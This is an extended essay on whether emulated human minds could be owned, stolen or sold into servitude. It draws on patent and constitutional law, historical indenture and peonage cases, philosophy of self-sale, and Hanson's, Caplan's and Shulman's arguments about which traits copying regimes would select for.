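Since 2011, US patent law has provided that "no patent may issue on a claim directed to or encompassing a human organism". IPWatchdog's *AIA Oddities* (2013) pointed out that Congress didn't define "human organism". USPTO's *2105 Patent Eligible Subject Matter* (2019), a chapter of the patent examiners' manual, quotes the congressman behind the rule, Dave Weldon, who wanted it to cover embryos and fetuses but not genes, stem cells or the many "non-biologic products used by humans". An emulation isn't biological, so a firm could argue that the ban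 doesn't cover her. Torrance's *A Natural Experiment on Innovation Without Patents* (2015) suggests that the ban could apply broadly if judges read it alongside earlier decisions against patents on human thought and bodily processes.

A 2014 federal appeals court ruling on Dolly, the cloned sheep, might also stop a firm from patenting the lawyer. The court refused a patent on clones like Dolly because she was an exact genetic copy of another sheep, with no markedly different characteristics. A firm would reply that software is markedly different from a brain. If judges compared the minds rather than the materials, a faithful copy of the lawyer would be unpatentable, but a version the firm had edited to be more obedient might qualify.

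A patent only lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for about twenty years. A farmer can own a sheep that nobody has patented, and a firm could run the lawyer without a patent on her. The ban on patenting her would keep one firm from monopolising her, but unless another law protected her, any firm with a copy of her scan could use it.

### Whether the running copy is a person

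In October 2011, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals and five individuals sued SeaWorld on behalf of five captive orcas. They argued that keeping the orcas violated the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude in the United States except as a punishment for crime. Judge Jeffrey Miller of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the suit in *Tilikum et al v. Sea World Parks & Entertainment, Inc. et al* (2012), holding that the amendment protects only humans.

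He relied partly on an 1864 dictionary, which defined slavery as the complete subjection of one person to another's will. He also cited an early Supreme Court opinion that "involuntary" servitude can apply only to human beings, and pointed out that only persons can be convicted of crimes.

Miller treated "human" and "person" as the same thing. He didn't have to choose between them because, in his view, an orca was neither. An emulation might be a person without being biologically human.

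A lawyer arguing that the Thirteenth Amendment protects an emulation could point out that she would act as though she had a will of her own, which an owner could subject to his, and that she could understand a criminal charge and answer it. The lawyer could also point out that the people freed in 1865 had been property under the law of the slave states, so earlier treatment as property can't be a reason to deny someone the amendment's protection.

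Her owner would answer that no court has convicted a program of a crime. He could add that Miller refused to let the amendment expand with changing conditions, although courts have allowed this for rights such as due process. Kerr, Bernstein and colleagues argue in an article on the orca case that the amendment outlaws slavery as a practice, whatever the victim's species. On that reading, the lawyer wouldn't have to prove that she was human. Miller took the opposite view, but a district court's decision doesn't bind other courts.

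Some states have already tried to rule out personhood for artificial intelligence. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded artificial intelligence from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising its personhood. The legislators were probably not thinking of emulations, and the lawyer could argue that her intelligence is natural, since it developed in a human brain and engineers only copied it.

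That argument would fail under a broader definition. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would deny personhood to any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, which describes an emulation almost exactly. But state law can't override the federal constitution, so if the Thirteenth Amendment covers the lawyer, no state can allow anyone to enslave her. If it doesn't, a law like the one proposed in Ohio could prevent a sympathetic state judge from helping her.

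She might instead claim to be the woman the hospital scanned, a human being who never lost her rights. But that woman would be legally dead, and her heirs would already have her property. If a thousand copies made the same claim, a judge could hardly return the property to all of them.

An early emulation would probably lose in court unless a legislature had already acted. The judges in the cases about Moore's cells, Thaler's picture and the SeaWorld orcas all declined to extend an old rule to something new, and in the first two they said that legislators should make such changes. The moral case for treating the lawyer as a person is much stronger than the case for an orca, and she would be a far more persuasive plaintiff because she could describe her own captivity, but her owner could keep her from contacting a court.

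### How ordinary rules could produce servitude

In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin use the Amazon comedy series *Upload* to show how copyright, contract and the denial of personhood could work together. In the series, a company called Horizen runs a digital afterlife, and its customers agree to the terms of service before they die. The hero, Nathan, has to accept them on a hospital trolley.

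Once uploaded, Nathan can't work for pay, own property or make contracts. Horizen owns whatever the uploads create. Nathan's girlfriend holds his account, so she controls what he buys, wears and eats. An account holder can freeze, alter or delete an upload. If Horizen breaks its terms, the uploads can't sue, since they aren't legal persons. Marinotti and Lubin point out that uploads could be made to do endless creative work under threat of deletion, although nobody in Nathan's world has passed a law allowing slavery.

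They also argue that a California court would probably uphold the terms. The court can refuse to enforce a take-it-or-leave-it contract with unconscionable (grossly one-sided) terms, but they think a court that didn't regard uploads as persons wouldn't count mistreating them as unfair.

This may be too pessimistic. California law tests whether a contract was unconscionable when the parties made it, and Nathan was then a living man with full legal rights. A judge could find it grossly unfair to make a dying man sign away the freedom of a mind that would remember being him. His estate might bring the case, though an heir who wanted to keep subscribing to the emulated Nathan would have no reason to. American copyright law also looks less favourable to Horizen after Thaler's defeat. The company might do better elsewhere. Marinotti and Lubin cite a Chinese court that gave the technology company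 Tencent the copyright in an article written by its software.

In the series, activists campaign for everyone's right to be uploaded rather than for the rights of uploads. Marinotti and Lubin take this as a warning. A law that guaranteed access to scanning but didn't define people's legal status afterwards could bring many more people under terms like Horizen's.

### Stolen scans

Even if the law answered every question in the lawyer's favour, a thief could still copy her scan. Hanson, who feared that one lost copy could become millions of slaves, compares such theft to software piracy. The lawyer would still have her own scan and might never know about the theft.

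Theft laws don't always cover this kind of loss. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied trading software from Goldman Sachs, partly because the code did not count as stolen "goods" under the law prosecutors had used. Congress broadened the law on trade secrets later that year. Prosecutors could charge someone who stole the lawyer's scan with hacking, but they could charge him with forced labour only if the copies were persons. If they weren't, a court might treat them as stolen data and return them to whichever company had the best claim.

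Compensation would be a poor substitute for preventing the theft of a brain scan. After hackers obtained data on about 6.9 million customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe in 2023, the company reached a $46.75 million settlement with the victims, which is less than $7 for each person affected. More than 40 states announced that they would share another $18 million, according to Law360's *States Will Get $18M From 23andMe Ch. 11 For Data Breach*. No payment can guarantee that every stolen copy is gone, and each remaining copy of a brain scan could become another captive.

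The number of captives a thief could keep depends on the cost of running them. At $20,000 a year each, a million copies of the lawyer would cost $20 billion a year, and that many computers would be very hard to hide. At $10 a year each, they would cost $10 million, which a criminal business might afford. Hanson's fear is therefore much more realistic once hardware is very cheap. By then, even fast policing might not be enough. If the police took a month to find a million copies running at human speed, the copies would have spent a total of about 83,000 years in captivity.

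Hanson expects uploads to be "somewhat paranoid about security". They might prefer physical bodies with artificial skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in or if the upload gives a command. They might also refuse to travel as data over a network without strong encryption.

A self-destructing skull works best for someone with a backup, but a backup is another thing to steal. Suppose each backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen each year, independently of the others. Over fifty years, a lawyer with one backup has about a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a copy. If she keeps ten to guard against fires and disk failures, the chance rises to 39 per cent. For most people today, losing all their data is worse than having someone copy it, but an emulation might reasonably prefer permanent death to a small chance of being copied into a million slaves.

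Encryption would help protect backups, since a thief who stole the encrypted file could not run it. The lawyer could split the key among five trustees so that any three could unlock her scan but two could not. This would also give her some control over who starts a copy, even in a country whose courts ignored her wishes.

She is harder to protect while she is running. An ordinary computer has to decrypt data before working on it, so whoever controls the machine may be able to read her state from its memory. Some processors can hide data from the machine's operator, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around these protections. It is also possible to compute on data while it stays encrypted, but this is far slower than ordinary computing and so would cost her more.

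Thieves could use encryption as well. Hanson notes that it might let people hide illegal uploading and copying, even from a world government. Police who found a suspicious computer might not be able to tell whether it held a company's accounts or a thousand emulated lawyers.

A rich emulation could buy her own computer, put it inside a guarded body and pay people to look for stolen copies of her. An emulation who earned only ten cents a year more than her upkeep would have to rent space on someone else's machine. Her contract might forbid the host to copy her, and a court might be willing to enforce it, but she would first have to find out that he had copied her.

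## Whether a person can sell themselves or their copies into slavery

A host wouldn't need to copy the lawyer secretly if she agreed to be copied. She might sell herself to him because she needed the money, or stay free and sell him the right to run copies of her. People have sold themselves since antiquity. Roman law allowed a free person over twenty to arrange his own sale and share the price, and in the decade before the Civil War, six American states passed laws that let free black people become slaves voluntarily. Ellerman cites both in *Inalienable Rights* to show that defenders of slavery often relied on consent.

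### Whether the law should enforce the sale

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery. We normally leave people's choices alone out of respect for their freedom, but a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices, so Mill thought respect for freedom could not be a reason to let him do it. He had also argued, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), that people are poor judges of their own interests when they try to make an irrevocable decision about what will be best for them in the distant future.

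The economist Walter Block (2003), in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability*, argues the opposite with the example of a poor man whose child will die without a $1 million treatment. A rich man offers the money if the father becomes his slave, whom he may order about and even kill as he likes, and the father is very willing. But the rich man won't pay if the police won't return a runaway slave. This is a hard case for Mill, because the father cares more about this one choice than about all the choices he would lose.

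Block argues more generally that people own themselves, and that someone who can't sell a thing doesn't own it, so people must be able to sell themselves. In his view, a slave who takes the money and runs away is a thief. Few libertarians agree. In 2003 Block knew of only one other who did, the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that he believed a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. According to Ellerman, Nozick had second thoughts later in life.

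Block's premise about ownership is doubtful, since a citizen's vote is hers even though she can't sell it. The charge of theft also doesn't show that anyone should return the slave. The libertarian Murray Rothbard thought that a man who accepted $1 million for a lifetime of obedience could leave whenever he liked, but would have to repay the money with interest. The father couldn't repay it, so the rich man still wouldn't offer it, which is a real drawback of Rothbard's rule.

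Rothbard argued that a man can sell his labour but can't get rid of his will. If he obeys gladly, he isn't yet a slave, and if his master has to use force, the slavery isn't voluntary. Block replies that a lobotomy can remove a person's will, as could a future "zombie" pill, an idea he borrows from the libertarian lawyer Stephan Kinsella. Editing an emulation might also remove its will. But an emulated lawyer without a will could hardly decide how to word a clause, so the edit would destroy most of what her owner paid for.

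Block's better reply is that the dispute is about who may use force on a person's body. Kinsella, though he opposes slave contracts, points out that a convicted criminal also keeps his will, and the state locks him up anyway. Rothbard therefore needs another reason why a master may not override the will of someone who once agreed to be a slave.

Ellerman argues that a person can't sell herself into slavery because she can't transfer her judgement or her responsibility for what she does, as she could a shovel. If a servant helps her master commit a crime, a court convicts them both, which shows that she remained responsible for her actions. A contract that treats her as her owner's tool is therefore a pretence, and Ellerman thinks the law should refuse to recognise it. He traces the argument to the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson, whose distinction between alienable and unalienable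 rights Thomas Jefferson used in the Declaration of Independence.

Ellerman's theory applies easily to emulations, because moving the lawyer's data to an owner's computer doesn't transfer her judgement to the owner. But an employee doesn't hand over her judgement either, even for a week, so the theory also invalidates ordinary employment contracts, as Ellerman accepts. Anyone who thinks the lawyer may take a salaried job needs another way to distinguish it from slavery, and the obvious difference is that she can quit the job.

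### What courts have enforced

Courts did not always protect the right to quit. In *White Servitude in Colonial America* (1981), the economic historian David Galenson studied indentured servants, who paid for their passage to America by signing away their labor, usually for four to seven years. Half to two-thirds of white immigrants to the British colonies between the 1630s and the Revolution came this way. A master could whip a servant or sell the rest of the contract, and courts lengthened the contracts of servants who ran away.

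Galenson found that indentured servants who went to the West Indies, where conditions were worse, served shorter terms, as did those who could read and write. This suggests that many servants had some bargaining power. An indenture resembles the start-up loan of a debt-bound emulation, except that the servant owed a number of years rather than a sum of money, so a fall in wages couldn't lengthen the term.

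American courts later turned against such contracts. Mary Clark was a black woman whom an earlier master had bought as a slave in Kentucky. In 1816, in Indiana, she signed an indenture to work for a man named Johnston for twenty years. She later asked a court to free her. In 1821 the Supreme Court of Indiana held that her request was enough to show that her service was now involuntary, and the state constitution forbade involuntary servitude. The judges said an employer whose worker leaves early can sue for damages but can't make her stay.

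An employer could still try to get the same result through debt. In 1907 Alonzo Bailey, a black farm worker in Alabama, took a $15 advance on a year's work at $12 a month and left after about five weeks. Alabama law treated leaving without repaying an advance as evidence of fraud, and it didn't let Bailey testify about his intentions. The court fined him $30 plus costs, with 136 days of hard labour if he didn't pay. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the US Supreme Court struck down the law as a form of peonage, which means forcing someone to work off a debt. Bailey still owed the money, but the state could not threaten him with prison to make him work it off.

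If the law treated the lawyer as a person, these decisions would let her promise ten years of work and leave after one, though she might owe damages. There are exceptions. Block points out that the law punishes soldiers who volunteer and then desert.

### When an emulation sells herself

Suppose a country did enforce such contracts and the lawyer sold herself for seven years. At a thousand times human speed, seven calendar years would feel to her like 7,000. If her term were instead measured in the time she experienced, her owner could run her at a thousandth of human speed and keep her for 7,000 calendar years. So the contract would have to specify how fast she ran as well as how long she served.

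If an emulation signed a seven-year contract, her owner could restore her to its first day whenever the last day approached. She would never remember serving more than seven years, however often he did it. A colonial servant could count the years and go to court when they were up, but an emulation would need someone outside her owner's control to keep the records.

The sale might also include the right to copy the lawyer. A thousand copies, each serving seven years, would do 7,000 years of work, though the buyer paid for only seven. If the copies are separate people, she has sold them as well as herself.

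### What a seller would charge for a thousand copies

A seller could also stay free herself and sell only her copies into slavery. Suppose the lawyer is already an emulation, and a firm offers her a fee to let it make 1,000 copies of her who will work as slaves. The original keeps the fee. Suppose also that she would give up $1 million to avoid a lifetime of slavery.

Suppose a woman is offered a fee to let 1,000 copies of her be made and enslaved. If she is sure she will remain the original and doesn't care about the copies, she might agree for $1,000, or a dollar a copy. If she thinks she is equally likely to wake up as any of the 1,001, she sees 1,000 chances in 1,001 of becoming a slave and one of being free to spend the fee, so she would want at least $1 billion.

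In general, if she thinks her chance of waking as a slave is p, the lowest fee she would accept is $1 million × p / (1 − p):

| Chance she gives to waking as a slave | Lowest fee |
|---|---|
| None | whatever her time is worth |
| 1 per cent | about $10,100 |
| 50 per cent | $1 million |
| 1,000 in 1,001 | $1 billion |

She might also be sure that she would remain the original but still care somewhat about the copies. If she cared about each copy 1 per cent as much as about herself, she would want $10 million.

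The firm needs only one seller, so if several lawyers are equally good, it will buy from the one who charges least, and she will probably be the one who cares least about her copies. A reader in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion thought that many people alive today don't identify with their possible copies, and that some would agree to be copied with little assurance about what would happen to the copy.

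The firm might regret the deal, because a woman who doesn't care about her copies may still care a great deal about herself. Every copy would wake up caring about herself just as much, and would remember expecting to be the free one.

A government could make people more careful about selling their copies by requiring a lottery after the copying. If a woman made 1,000 copies, all 1,001 would take part, and the winner would get both the fee and her freedom. Even if she were sure that she would remain the original, she would know that the original would almost certainly lose. The lottery would not make it acceptable to enslave the 1,000 losers, but it could help with milder contracts, because the seller would have to take seriously the terms she might live under.

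A person could sell copies of themselves without selling them into slavery. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* suggests that social scientists could pay people to make copies who would try out different cities, schools or ways of life. It warns that this could go badly wrong if the law didn't protect informed consent.

### Whether a copy has to keep the seller's promise

The firm would say that each copy consented, because each remembers signing the contract. A copy who relies on the seller's legal training and wants to keep the seller's friends can't easily deny that the seller's signature is also hers.

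In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a similar case, in which surgeons transplanted each half of his brain into a different body and two people woke up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, since they are two people, but he thought each would have everything that normally makes survival matter. If he is right, the seller is mistaken to dismiss her copies as other people, because she has as much reason to care about what happens to each of them as about the woman who keeps the fee.

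Making copies of herself doesn't give a woman the right to sell them into slavery. Parfit thought it could be morally wrong, and not just foolish, for someone to ruin her own later life, because her later self is in some ways like another person. A woman who signs away her copies harms someone who can't yet object, as a young woman does when she takes up smoking.

Another of Parfit's examples supports the firm's case better. A young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man, whatever the middle-aged man said. But the nobleman is giving away land, and he doesn't commit his later self to a life of forced labour or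 arrange for another version of himself to keep the proceeds.

Under the American decisions, the firm's contract would fail whether or not a court considered the copy to be the woman who signed it. If she is the same woman, she is in Mary Clark's position, and her wish to leave shows that the service is involuntary. If she is someone else, the contract doesn't bind her because she never signed it.

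Even on Block's view, the contract would be hard to enforce. He agrees with John Locke that nobody can transfer more power than he has, and argues from this that a master can't order his slave to kill. If the copies are different people who own themselves, the seller had no right to sell them. If they are the same person as the seller, then the free woman also signed the contract, and the firm has to explain why she needn't serve. The contract could exempt whoever is running on a particular computer. That would make clear who must serve, but the other 1,000 would get nothing in return for their freedom.

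### The slave child

The firm might drop the claim about consent and say that the copies have no complaint because they would not otherwise exist. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), Kavka tested this kind of argument with a couple who sign a $50,000 contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a rich man as a slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. Without the contract, the couple would almost certainly have conceived at a different time and had a different child, so it is hard to say that the contract made this child worse off, although nearly everyone thinks the couple did something terrible.

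The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes several replies. A few philosophers, including David Boonin, accept that choices like the couple's are not wrong. Others say the couple violated the child's right not to be a slave, even if they didn't make the child worse off. James Woodward compares this with an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still treated him unjustly.

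Parfit doubted that an appeal to the child's rights could settle the matter, because someone who is glad to be alive might waive the right. David Velleman answers that being glad to exist doesn't mean giving up what one was owed at birth. It also seems harsh to say that an enslaved couple who can't escape violate their child's rights by having it, even though the child will be a slave too. An account based on exploitation avoids this problem, because the couple with the contract use their child to make money and the enslaved couple do not. By that standard, the lawyer who sells 1,000 copies also does wrong.

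Kavka's argument is weaker for emulations. A child conceived a month later would be a different person, but a saved state doesn't change while it sits on a drive, so whoever starts a copy as a slave could have started the same copy as a free worker. If anyone would have paid to run the copy as a free worker, the firm can't say that slavery was her only chance of existing.

Even then, the argument is only about starting her. Once she is running, freeing her would make her better off without undoing her existence. Slave owners did argue that people owed lifelong service in return for their upbringing. Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist whom Ellerman quotes, said that a slave's child could not leave without the master's consent, because the master had fed the child long before it could do useful work.

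The firm could fairly reply that it would stop making copies if courts freed them all. People who think, as Hanson does, that it is good to create lives worth living would have to count this as a drawback of the law. But the same argument would justify Kavka's contract, since a ban on selling babies also prevents some lives worth living.

### Agreeing to the terms in advance

Under Hanson's proposal, the person about to be copied would agree on the copy's behalf to the terms of its life, including that it ends when the copy can no longer pay for its hardware. He writes on Overcoming Bias that he expects some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully.

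The proposal has some merit, since nobody knows better than the lawyer what a copy of her would find bearable, and she has good reason to bargain hard if she expects to wake up as the copy. But she might accept bad terms because she expects to remain the original. In his 1994 essay, Hanson supposes that a neutral person would agree to a copy if the copy's life would be better than not existing, a standard that the life of Kavka's slave child meets.

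The lawyer might also be wrong about how she will feel. She may sincerely agree at nine in the morning that a copy should end at five, but the copy may want to live when the time comes. Hanson doesn't expect short-lived copies to resist being ended, but Reason's review *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* doubts this.

A reader in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion asked what would happen if someone arranged for one copy to benefit while another suffered abuse. Such an agreement is useless if the abused copy can appeal to a law against abuse, but if the copy can't, the law doesn't protect anyone whose predecessor was willing to sign.

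A court could enforce some terms and not others, much as the Supreme Court did in Bailey's case. It might hold the copy to a debt and to the limited resources she started with, while refusing to make her obey anyone. That would preserve much of what Hanson wants from contracts between copies without allowing slavery. His rule that a copy ends when she runs out of money is harder to classify, because she dies if she doesn't work, even though nobody forces her to.

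Readers of Overcoming Bias discussed a different approach, in which every emulation would start with a set of rights and decide for herself whether to waive them. One argued that this would stop people from making emulations to abuse them, while still letting emulations accept unusual jobs. Another thought some rights should be impossible to waive, because giving them up would affect people who want to keep theirs.

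### What a careful seller might ask for

The short story *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (LoadBear, 2015) describes the terms in more detail. It is written as a user's manual for an emulated man who lets anyone download and run him because he wants as many backups as possible, so that at least one copy survives indefinitely.

In return for a copy's work, whoever starts him must not torture him or charge him an unreasonable debt for starting him. If he has no reasonable chance of paying off the debt, he must go free. Edits and rollbacks need his consent, which doesn't count if he is drunk. An operator who no longer wants him should pause and store him, or pass him to someone who will.

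The most useful term requires each copy to have uncensored contact with at least one outside body from a list that includes the Government of Canada. Without it, nobody could check whether the operator was following the other terms. If an operator cuts off contact, LoadBear considers himself free and looks for another server.

He has two reasons to keep the agreement. The operator can slow him down or delete him, and a record of keeping promises encourages other people to run more copies. The second reason applies only if people find out how he behaves. An operator who ran him secretly would lose his cooperation and, according to the manual, might face charges ranging from murder to copyright infringement. But a copy on a machine with no outside connection couldn't report the crime or move to another server.

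LoadBear's aim may also lead him to take risks with individual copies. If a hundred strangers run him and one tortures him, his chance of surviving somewhere has still gone up. A seller who thought she might wake up as the tortured copy would probably want a way to inspect the operator's computers first.

### A choice between service and deletion

An owner might start a copy of the lawyer without any prior agreement and tell her that he will delete her unless she agrees to serve him. Caplan's suggestion on Econlib to give test copies life-or-death incentives would put those copies in much the same position.

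In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a defeated soldier who promises to serve the victor in exchange for his life is bound by that promise and becomes the victor's servant by his own agreement. Most modern courts would call this duress and refuse to enforce the promise.

If an emulated mind agrees to serve her owner so that he won't delete her, her agreement gives him no right that he didn't already have. The owner might say that he isn't threatening her, because she had no life before he started her and he is offering her more of it. Whether he is threatening her depends on whether he has the right to delete her. If she is a person and deletion is killing, his offer is no better than a robber's offer to let his victim live. If he may delete her whenever he likes, he doesn't need her consent to control her.

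Suppose instead that the owner has no duty to keep paying for her hardware, and will switch her off when the money runs out. He then resembles a ship's captain who finds someone in trouble at sea. In 1903 an English court heard the case of a tug master who had demanded "£1,000 or no rope" from a ship in danger. The ship's master agreed, but the court set the bargain aside and awarded £200. A court could likewise let the owner recover what he had spent on the lawyer, plus a reasonable profit, without making her give up her freedom.

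Being able to refuse without dying would help her more. If the law required the owner to store her safely or let another host take her, as LoadBear's manual recommends, she could compare his terms with someone else's. Storage is cheap, but a paused copy can't look for a better offer, so somebody outside would have to do it for her.

The law would also have to stop the owner from repeatedly restarting the same saved state until a copy agreed to serve. If only 1 per cent of copies would agree, the owner would delete an average of 99 who refused before finding one who accepted, and could then show a court that copy's signature without mentioning the others.

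## Which traits each labour regime would favour

Suppose one copy in 100 agrees to serve an owner. If the owner makes his next thousand workers from that copy, they will all start out willing to serve, and the 99 who refused will have no successors. Whoever chooses which emulation to copy therefore also chooses which traits spread. An owner, a lender, the worker herself or her whole lineage might make that choice, and each would favour different traits.

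### How fast a trait could spread

Suppose two lawyers' lineages start the same size, and in every round of copying the first makes 1 per cent more copies than the second. The first will be about twice as large as the second after 70 rounds, and about a thousand times as large after 700.

Seven hundred human generations take about 17,000 years. Hanson writes in the *Introduction* to his book that a typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human. If such emulations made new copies once per subjective day, 700 rounds of copying would take about 17 hours. An employer who noticed the difference could act even faster by dropping the second lawyer the next morning.

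Copying spreads traits but doesn't create them. Hanson expected in 1994 that the few early uploads with the most extreme values would soon dominate, and that further change would then depend on how far people's values drift as they age or adapt to harsh conditions. He expected plenty of variety, arguing that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart, and that a member of a million-copy family would try even harder to be different. But the psychologist Thomas Bouchard and his colleagues reported in 1990 that identical twins raised apart were about as alike in personality as those raised together, which gives his argument less support than he suggests.

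### Four ways of choosing a template

| Regime | Who chooses the next template | What the chooser wants | Traits favoured | Traits that die out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-owning workers | The workers, using their own savings | Long-run wealth for the lineage | Thrift, initiative, patience | Love of luxury, reluctance to be copied |
| Debt-bound workers | Lenders | Repayment | Reliability, pliable values, contentment with little | Costly or risky ambitions |
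| Owned workers | Owners | Profit after the cost of control | Obedience | Wish to leave or to save |
| Lineages that own themselves collectively | The lineage | Success of the whole lineage | Self-sacrifice, loyalty to other copies | Concern for one's own survival |

Thrift matters to self-owning workers because they have to pay for their own copies. Suppose two lawyers each earn $22,000 a year, which is $2,000 more than their running costs, and a new copy costs $20,000. One saves the whole $2,000 and can buy a copy every ten years. The other spends half of it on virtual holidays and needs twenty years. If all their copies behave the same way and wages hold steady, the first lineage has 1,024 members after a century and the second has 32.

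In his 1994 essay, Hanson predicts that selection will favour whoever earns the best long-term return on new copies, new skills and leisure. People who are shy about copying fall behind. Those who copy themselves for pleasure multiply for a while, then are outcompeted. Luxuries disappear unless they raise output, as a holiday can if the better work afterwards makes up for the time off. Hanson doesn't mention initiative, but selection would presumably favour it, because a lawyer with no owner has to find her own clients.

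He also expects attitudes to risk to change. Evolved minds would value the results of any short period roughly logarithmically, which means treating each doubling of wealth as equally good. Suppose a project is equally likely to double the money put into it or lose 60 per cent of it, for an average profit of 20 per cent. A lineage that staked everything on one such project after another would keep only 80 per cent of its wealth after one success and one failure (2 × 0.4), and 11 per cent after ten of each. If a thousand members each tried a separate project and pooled the results, the lineage would gain close to 20 per cent every round. Selection would therefore favour lineages that never risk everything at once but whose individual copies take big risks with their own survival.

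A lender has less reason to want a bold borrower. Hanson thinks investors would seek out the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be most likely to repay. Suppose two lawyers each have running costs of $20,000 a year. One is certain to earn $26,000 a year. The other wants to open up a new field of law, and has an equal chance of succeeding and earning $60,000 a year or failing and earning $20,000. If both owe $5,000 a year, the first always pays it and the second pays an average of $2,500, so fixed loans would select for caution. Joint investments, which Hanson also suggested, would select for ambition, because if the lender takes half of whatever each lawyer earns above her running costs, the first pays $3,000 a year and the second an average of $10,000.

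Pliable values are different from obedience. Lenders would have no reason to select against a wish to leave, because a borrower who leaves a bad employer for one who pays more is more likely to repay the loan.

Owners would favour docility, even at some loss of output. Suppose an able but restless lawyer produces work worth 100 a year, and her owner spends 15 on guarding her and undoing her refusals. A more docile lawyer produces 92 and costs 2 to control. Before upkeep, the owner makes 85 from the first and 90 from the second, so he copies the second. If both were free, nobody would pay to guard them, and the first would have more to spend on copies of herself. An owner who let workers buy their freedom, as some slaveholders did, might still want a lawyer who saved money, but an owner who meant to keep her would not.

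### Lineages that sacrifice their members

Shulman describes the fourth regime, in which superorganisms gain an advantage because their members let the group delete them whenever a fresher copy could make better use of the computer. Once competition has pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, he argues, even a modest gain in output lets a superorganism outbid its rivals for computers. Emulations who care about their own survival can then no longer afford to run. He expects superorganisms to become most of the population in an unregulated market.

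He gives several reasons someone might accept deletion. She might believe that she survives in any copy psychologically continuous with her. She might be like a soldier who would die for her country, and would do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Or she might want the computer to go to whichever copy will do more good.

Superorganisms would also be good at limiting their own copying. A firm that spends heavily on improving a template loses the benefit if the improved workers copy themselves until their wage falls to subsistence. The firm could ask courts to enforce a limit, but members of a lineage with shared aims would keep to it voluntarily, and the profits could pay for the next improvement.

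The same disposition could make a lineage dangerous. Shulman imagines a war in which the side that strikes first wins but loses nine-tenths of its population in the retaliation. Those losses would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but he thinks they would be no worse than a normal day's deletions for a superorganism that can replace its members once it has built more computers.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that shared values usually hold small groups together much better than large ones. Values are more unified within a single brain than across a family or a species, and within a team or firm than across a nation. As parts of a large group adapt to different work, their values may drift apart, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive. He expects workers copied from the same heavily trained template to cooperate somewhat better because they are so alike.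 But he would still rely mainly on property and contracts, which have long worked for farmers who competed with one another and could starve.

If Hanson is right, selection would still favour people who keep to the terms on which they were copied, but that takes much less devotion than Shulman describes. The outcome depends partly on how often copies would break those terms if nobody could enforce them.

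### What all four would favour

All four choosers would want someone who works hard, learns quickly, stays sane with little leisure and accepts that a copy will end. These traits would let self-owning lawyers do short jobs cheaply, lenders recover more of their money, owners end copies at five o'clock without trouble, and lineages reuse ended copies' computers.

An emulated mind can accept the end of a copy without being meek. A self-owning lawyer might care little about losing one afternoon's memories and still fight anyone who tried to take control of her lineage. An owner would want to select against that resistance while keeping the indifference to lost memories.

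Hanson's summary of his book describes emulations as more conscientious, agreeable and work-oriented than people today, and less neurotic, but also "more defiant of rules and authority when young". That may fit with his view that employers want workers whose output varies little but trainees who vary a great deal. An employer loses little if a rebellious trainee fails, and can copy her a million times if she turns out to be brilliant.

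### Whether owners would want docile workers

Caplan raised the most extreme version of the owned worker when he asked why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that people have always varied in how much they work and submit. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and employees today accept being ranked more openly than most foragers would have. He grants that emulations may be somewhat more submissive than modern workers, but thinks they would still be recognisably human.

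Caplan argues in *Robin's Turing Test* that owners would favour docile slaves because docility saves them the expense of torturing and frightening their slaves. He points out that owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers", and he thinks emulation would achieve the same result more quickly. Elsewhere, Caplan says employers could select people with docile personalities before making any copies.

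Caplan understates the evidence from slave breakers. In *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass* (1845), Douglass describes the year he spent with Edward Covey, a poor Maryland farmer known for breaking young slaves. Some owners let Covey have their slaves' labour for a year at a very low rent so that he would train them, in effect paying for obedience with the rent they gave up.

Douglass also writes that the treatment dulled his mind and that he no longer wanted to read. That might not have mattered much to someone who wanted a field hand, but it would ruin a lawyer. The effect didn't last, either. He fought Covey off, and four years later he escaped.

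Hanson's case against docility rests partly on what slave buyers paid for. In his Overcoming Bias review of the slavery literature, he lists what raised a slave's price in the South, including youth, artisan skills and a guarantee of good health. He found no data on docility, and says that research on slave buying and modern hiring doesn't put much emphasis on it. The lack of data is weak evidence that buyers didn't care about docility, since sellers could record a slave's age much more easily than his temperament.

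A guarantee against running away also raised a slave's price, so buyers certainly cared about that one kind of disobedience. *Sequential Sales as a Test of Adverse Selection* (Pritchett and Smith, 2013) describes a Louisiana law of 1829, passed out of fear of slave revolts, that required a certificate for most slaves brought in from other states. At least two property owners from the slave's home county had to swear that he had a good moral character and was "not in the habit of running away". Sellers also had to disclose a slave's "vices". Bullard's opinion in *Winn v. Twogood* (1836) concerns a buyer who sued to cancel a sale because the man he had bought was a habitual runaway and thief. The seller had bought him as a notorious runaway.

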